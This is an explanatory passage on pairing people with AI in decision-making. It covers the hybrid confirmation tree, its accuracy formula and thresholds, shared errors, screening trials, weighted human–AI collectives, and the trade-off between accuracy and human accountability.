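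People could get much of the same benefit by accepting more advice. A judge with a $d'$ of 0.43 and the best possible $c$ would adopt about 91% of right advice and 82% of wrong advice, for a net gain of about 8.5 points, barely more than the 8 points from always following the AI. To gain much more, the judge would have to get better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

One of the datasets shows how much accuracy people can lose by being reluctant to follow an AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone, and the AI was right 87% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer along with a statement of its accuracy, they beat the tree by 6 percentage points. When the AI is far better than people are, telling them how accurate it is may therefore be a cheaper remedy than adding a second person.

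The model correctly predicted whether the tree or advice would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because the researchers calculated $H$ and $F$ from the same answers whose accuracy the model predicted.

### How accurate the tree can be

If everyone's errors are independent, the tree's accuracy depends only on the accuracy of each person, $h$, and of the AI, $p$:

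$$\text{accuracy} = hp + h^2(1-p) + (1-h)\,p\,h$$

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong but both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong, but the AI and the tie-breaker are right.

Suppose each person is right 70% of the time. With an AI that is right 77% of the time, the terms are 0.539, 0.113 and 0.162, which sum to 0.81. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the total is 0.87, below the AI's own 0.90. The table also shows how often a person of the same accuracy would be right with advice, assuming they adopt opposing advice 34% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong.

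| AI alone | Person with advice | Hybrid confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 74% |
| 70% | 73% | 78% |
| 77% | 75% | 81% |
| 85% | 77% | 85% |
| 90% | 78% | 87% |
| 100% | 80% | 91% |

The tree always beats advice in this table, but it beats the AI only until the AI reaches an accuracy of about 84%. That is also how often two such people are right when they agree. Since the tree overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it, it helps only if two people who agree are more reliable than the AI. In general, the AI alone is better once its accuracy exceeds

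$$\frac{h^2}{h^2 + (1-h)^2}$$

This threshold is 69% for people who are right 60% of the time, 94% for those right 80% of the time, and 99% for those right 90% of the time. A team of excellent diagnosticians could therefore improve on a very good AI, but adding people who find the task hard would reduce the accuracy of even a moderately good one.

The tree's accuracy rises with the AI's, but more slowly. When each person is right 70% of the time, each extra percentage point of AI accuracy adds 0.42 points to the tree's. Even with a perfect AI, the tree would be right only 91% of the time, because in the other 9% of cases both people would be wrong and would overrule the AI.

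The tree does worst when people are close to guessing. In the hotel review task, the tie-breaker was right only about half the time, and the formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 70%, although the AI was right 87% of the time. All three displays that beat the tree were used in this task.

### Errors that people share with the AI

The formula overestimates the tree's accuracy when people and the AI find the same cases hard. In the 10 datasets, the tie-breaker was right only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. If errors had been independent, the tie-breaker would have been right about 70% of the time, as on any other case. The formula gives an accuracy of about 81% for the tree, but the averages from the datasets give about 77%.

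People's errors also overlap. In *Tool and Trainer?*, a 2025 experiment on cancer diagnosis, people without AI were right 67.8% of the time and their majority votes 70.5%. If their errors had been independent, the majority votes would have been right 75.6% of the time, so shared errors removed about two-thirds of the possible gain. For this reason, an AI can be a better third voter than another person even if it is no more accurate.

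Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested this on six datasets covering skin cancer, deepfakes, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. The tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three people in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It also beat majority votes of 15 people. In five of the datasets, people's answers overlapped more with other people's than with the AI's.

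But the tree was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets, even for rearrest, where the AI was a simple equation that used a defendant's age and number of previous crimes and was only slightly more accurate than people. By the formula, a tree that combined two sources so close in accuracy should have been more accurate than either. The most likely reason it wasn't is that the equation and the people tended to make the same mistakes.

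### The cost of a second person

The expected number of people per case is 1 plus the chance that the first person and the AI disagree. If the person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 77% of the time and their errors are independent, the expected number is 1.39, compared with 2.42 for a majority vote of three people. In the comparison with advice, Berger and colleagues report tie-breaks in 22% to 49% of cases, though their detailed results give 20% for expert endoscopists.

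The tree therefore adds between a fifth and a half to the work of an organisation that now has one person per case, but saves labour in one that already has two. Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram and get a further opinion, called *arbitration*, when they disagree. Replacing the second radiologist with an AI turns this into a confirmation tree. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, distinguishes this from two other uses of AI, deciding which images get a second reader and showing marks to radiologists. The Swedish trial combined those two other uses.

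*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) simulated the change on 275,900 screening cases. Arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3% of cases, but the radiologists' workload fell by 30.0% to 44.8%. The larger saving would be expected if an arbitration takes as much work as an ordinary reading, but the saving is about 30% if it takes four times as much.

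In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases from a sample of 50,000 women in Britain. With AI as the second reader, sensitivity and specificity were no worse than with two radiologists, within a margin of 5%. The arbitrators overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but also some correct ones, for women whose cancers were found later. Cases like these, where two people outvote the AI when it is right, limit how well the tree can perform.

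*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) tested a way around this. The ordinary readers could not see the AI's result. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI had flagged her for recall, two or three senior radiologists reviewed the image with the AI's marks on it. The advice was therefore shown only after the ordinary readers had recorded independent judgements, when the senior radiologists needed to know what the AI had found.

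Organisations can also choose who breaks ties. Berger and colleagues ranked people by their accuracy without advice. When someone from the top third broke ties, the tree beat advice by 17 points for first judges from the bottom third and by 5.6 points for those from the top third. When someone from the bottom third broke ties, the tree did 1 to 3.3 points worse than advice. The researchers ranked people by the same answers they used in the tree, so these figures exaggerate how much a good tie-breaker helps. It still makes sense to save the most experienced people for disputed cases.

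### Mixed groups of people and AI

A rule can combine more than three answers and give some more weight than others. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined diagnoses this way for 2,133 written medical cases. Physicians on an online platform had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses for these cases. The researchers asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for their five most likely diagnoses of each case.

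Software matched the answers to standard medical terms, so two names for one disease counted as the same diagnosis. Each diagnosis scored points for its place on a list, with first place worth twice as much as second and three times as much as third. The researchers weighted these points by how accurate the source had been on other cases, and the diagnosis with the most points ranked first.

Adding one physician's diagnoses to a model's improved accuracy for every model, although most of the models were better than the average physician. When a model's list left out the right diagnosis, a physician included it in 30% to 38% of cases. Asking an open-ended question probably helped too. On a yes-or-no question, two sources that are both wrong always agree, but wrong diagnoses are spread across thousands of possible diseases, so a diagnosis that two sources share is more likely to be right.

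The best model gained the least from adding a physician, so the benefit may well be smaller with today's much stronger models. Zöller and colleagues also expect a smaller gain in ordinary practice, because the platform's editors chose cases partly for their teaching value.

Combining the judgements of people and language models doesn't always help, especially if they aren't weighted well. In *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025), people and 18 language models judged whether news headlines were genuine or altered. The table shows the accuracy of groups of eight.

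| Group | Simple average | Weights learned for each topic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Language models | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| Mixed | 64.1% | 77.7% |

With a simple average, the mixed group was slightly worse than the models alone. With weights based on how well each member had judged headlines on the same topic, it was better than either the models or the people alone. Pairs of models averaged 0.86 on a measure of how much their errors overlapped, and pairs of people averaged 0.39, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means the most overlap possible. The people were less accurate than the models, but their mistakes were more varied, and the weights let the group benefit from that variety. An organisation needs a record of each person's past answers to do the same.

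If one source is much more accurate than another, combining them can give a worse result than using the better one alone. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked language models, 346 managers and three trained investors to predict which of 30 Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. They measured how well each predicted ranking matched the real one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and the best investor 0.45. Combining the two gave 0.67. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap" in which human judgement adds noise to a better forecast.

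Sometimes the human forecasts are better. *ForecastGym* (2026) compared four AI models with prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price gives a probability. Forecasts were scored by their squared distance from what happened, so lower is better. The average of the four models scored 0.219 and the market scored 0.176. A blend that gave the models 20% of the weight scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market alone.

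### Who is responsible for the decision

If the AI alone is more accurate than the tree, the main reason to use the tree is to keep people responsible. Berger and colleagues argue that people, unlike algorithms, can be legally and morally accountable, and note that the European AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses. In the tree, at least one person has independently reached every final answer, which is a more meaningful kind of approval than accepting a recommendation on a screen. The tree also keeps people practising the task without help.

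It is less clear who is responsible when the tie-breaker sides with the AI. The first person may have noticed something that the AI and the tie-breaker missed, but the rule only counts answers, so nobody has to consider that person's reasons. An organisation could let the first person explain, but the tie-breaker would then be taking advice, with the risks that brings.

How much accuracy is lost by keeping people in charge depends on how good the AI is. If people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the tree makes three more mistakes per 100 cases than the AI alone. Showing the advice to one person leads to about 12 more mistakes per 100 cases than the AI alone.
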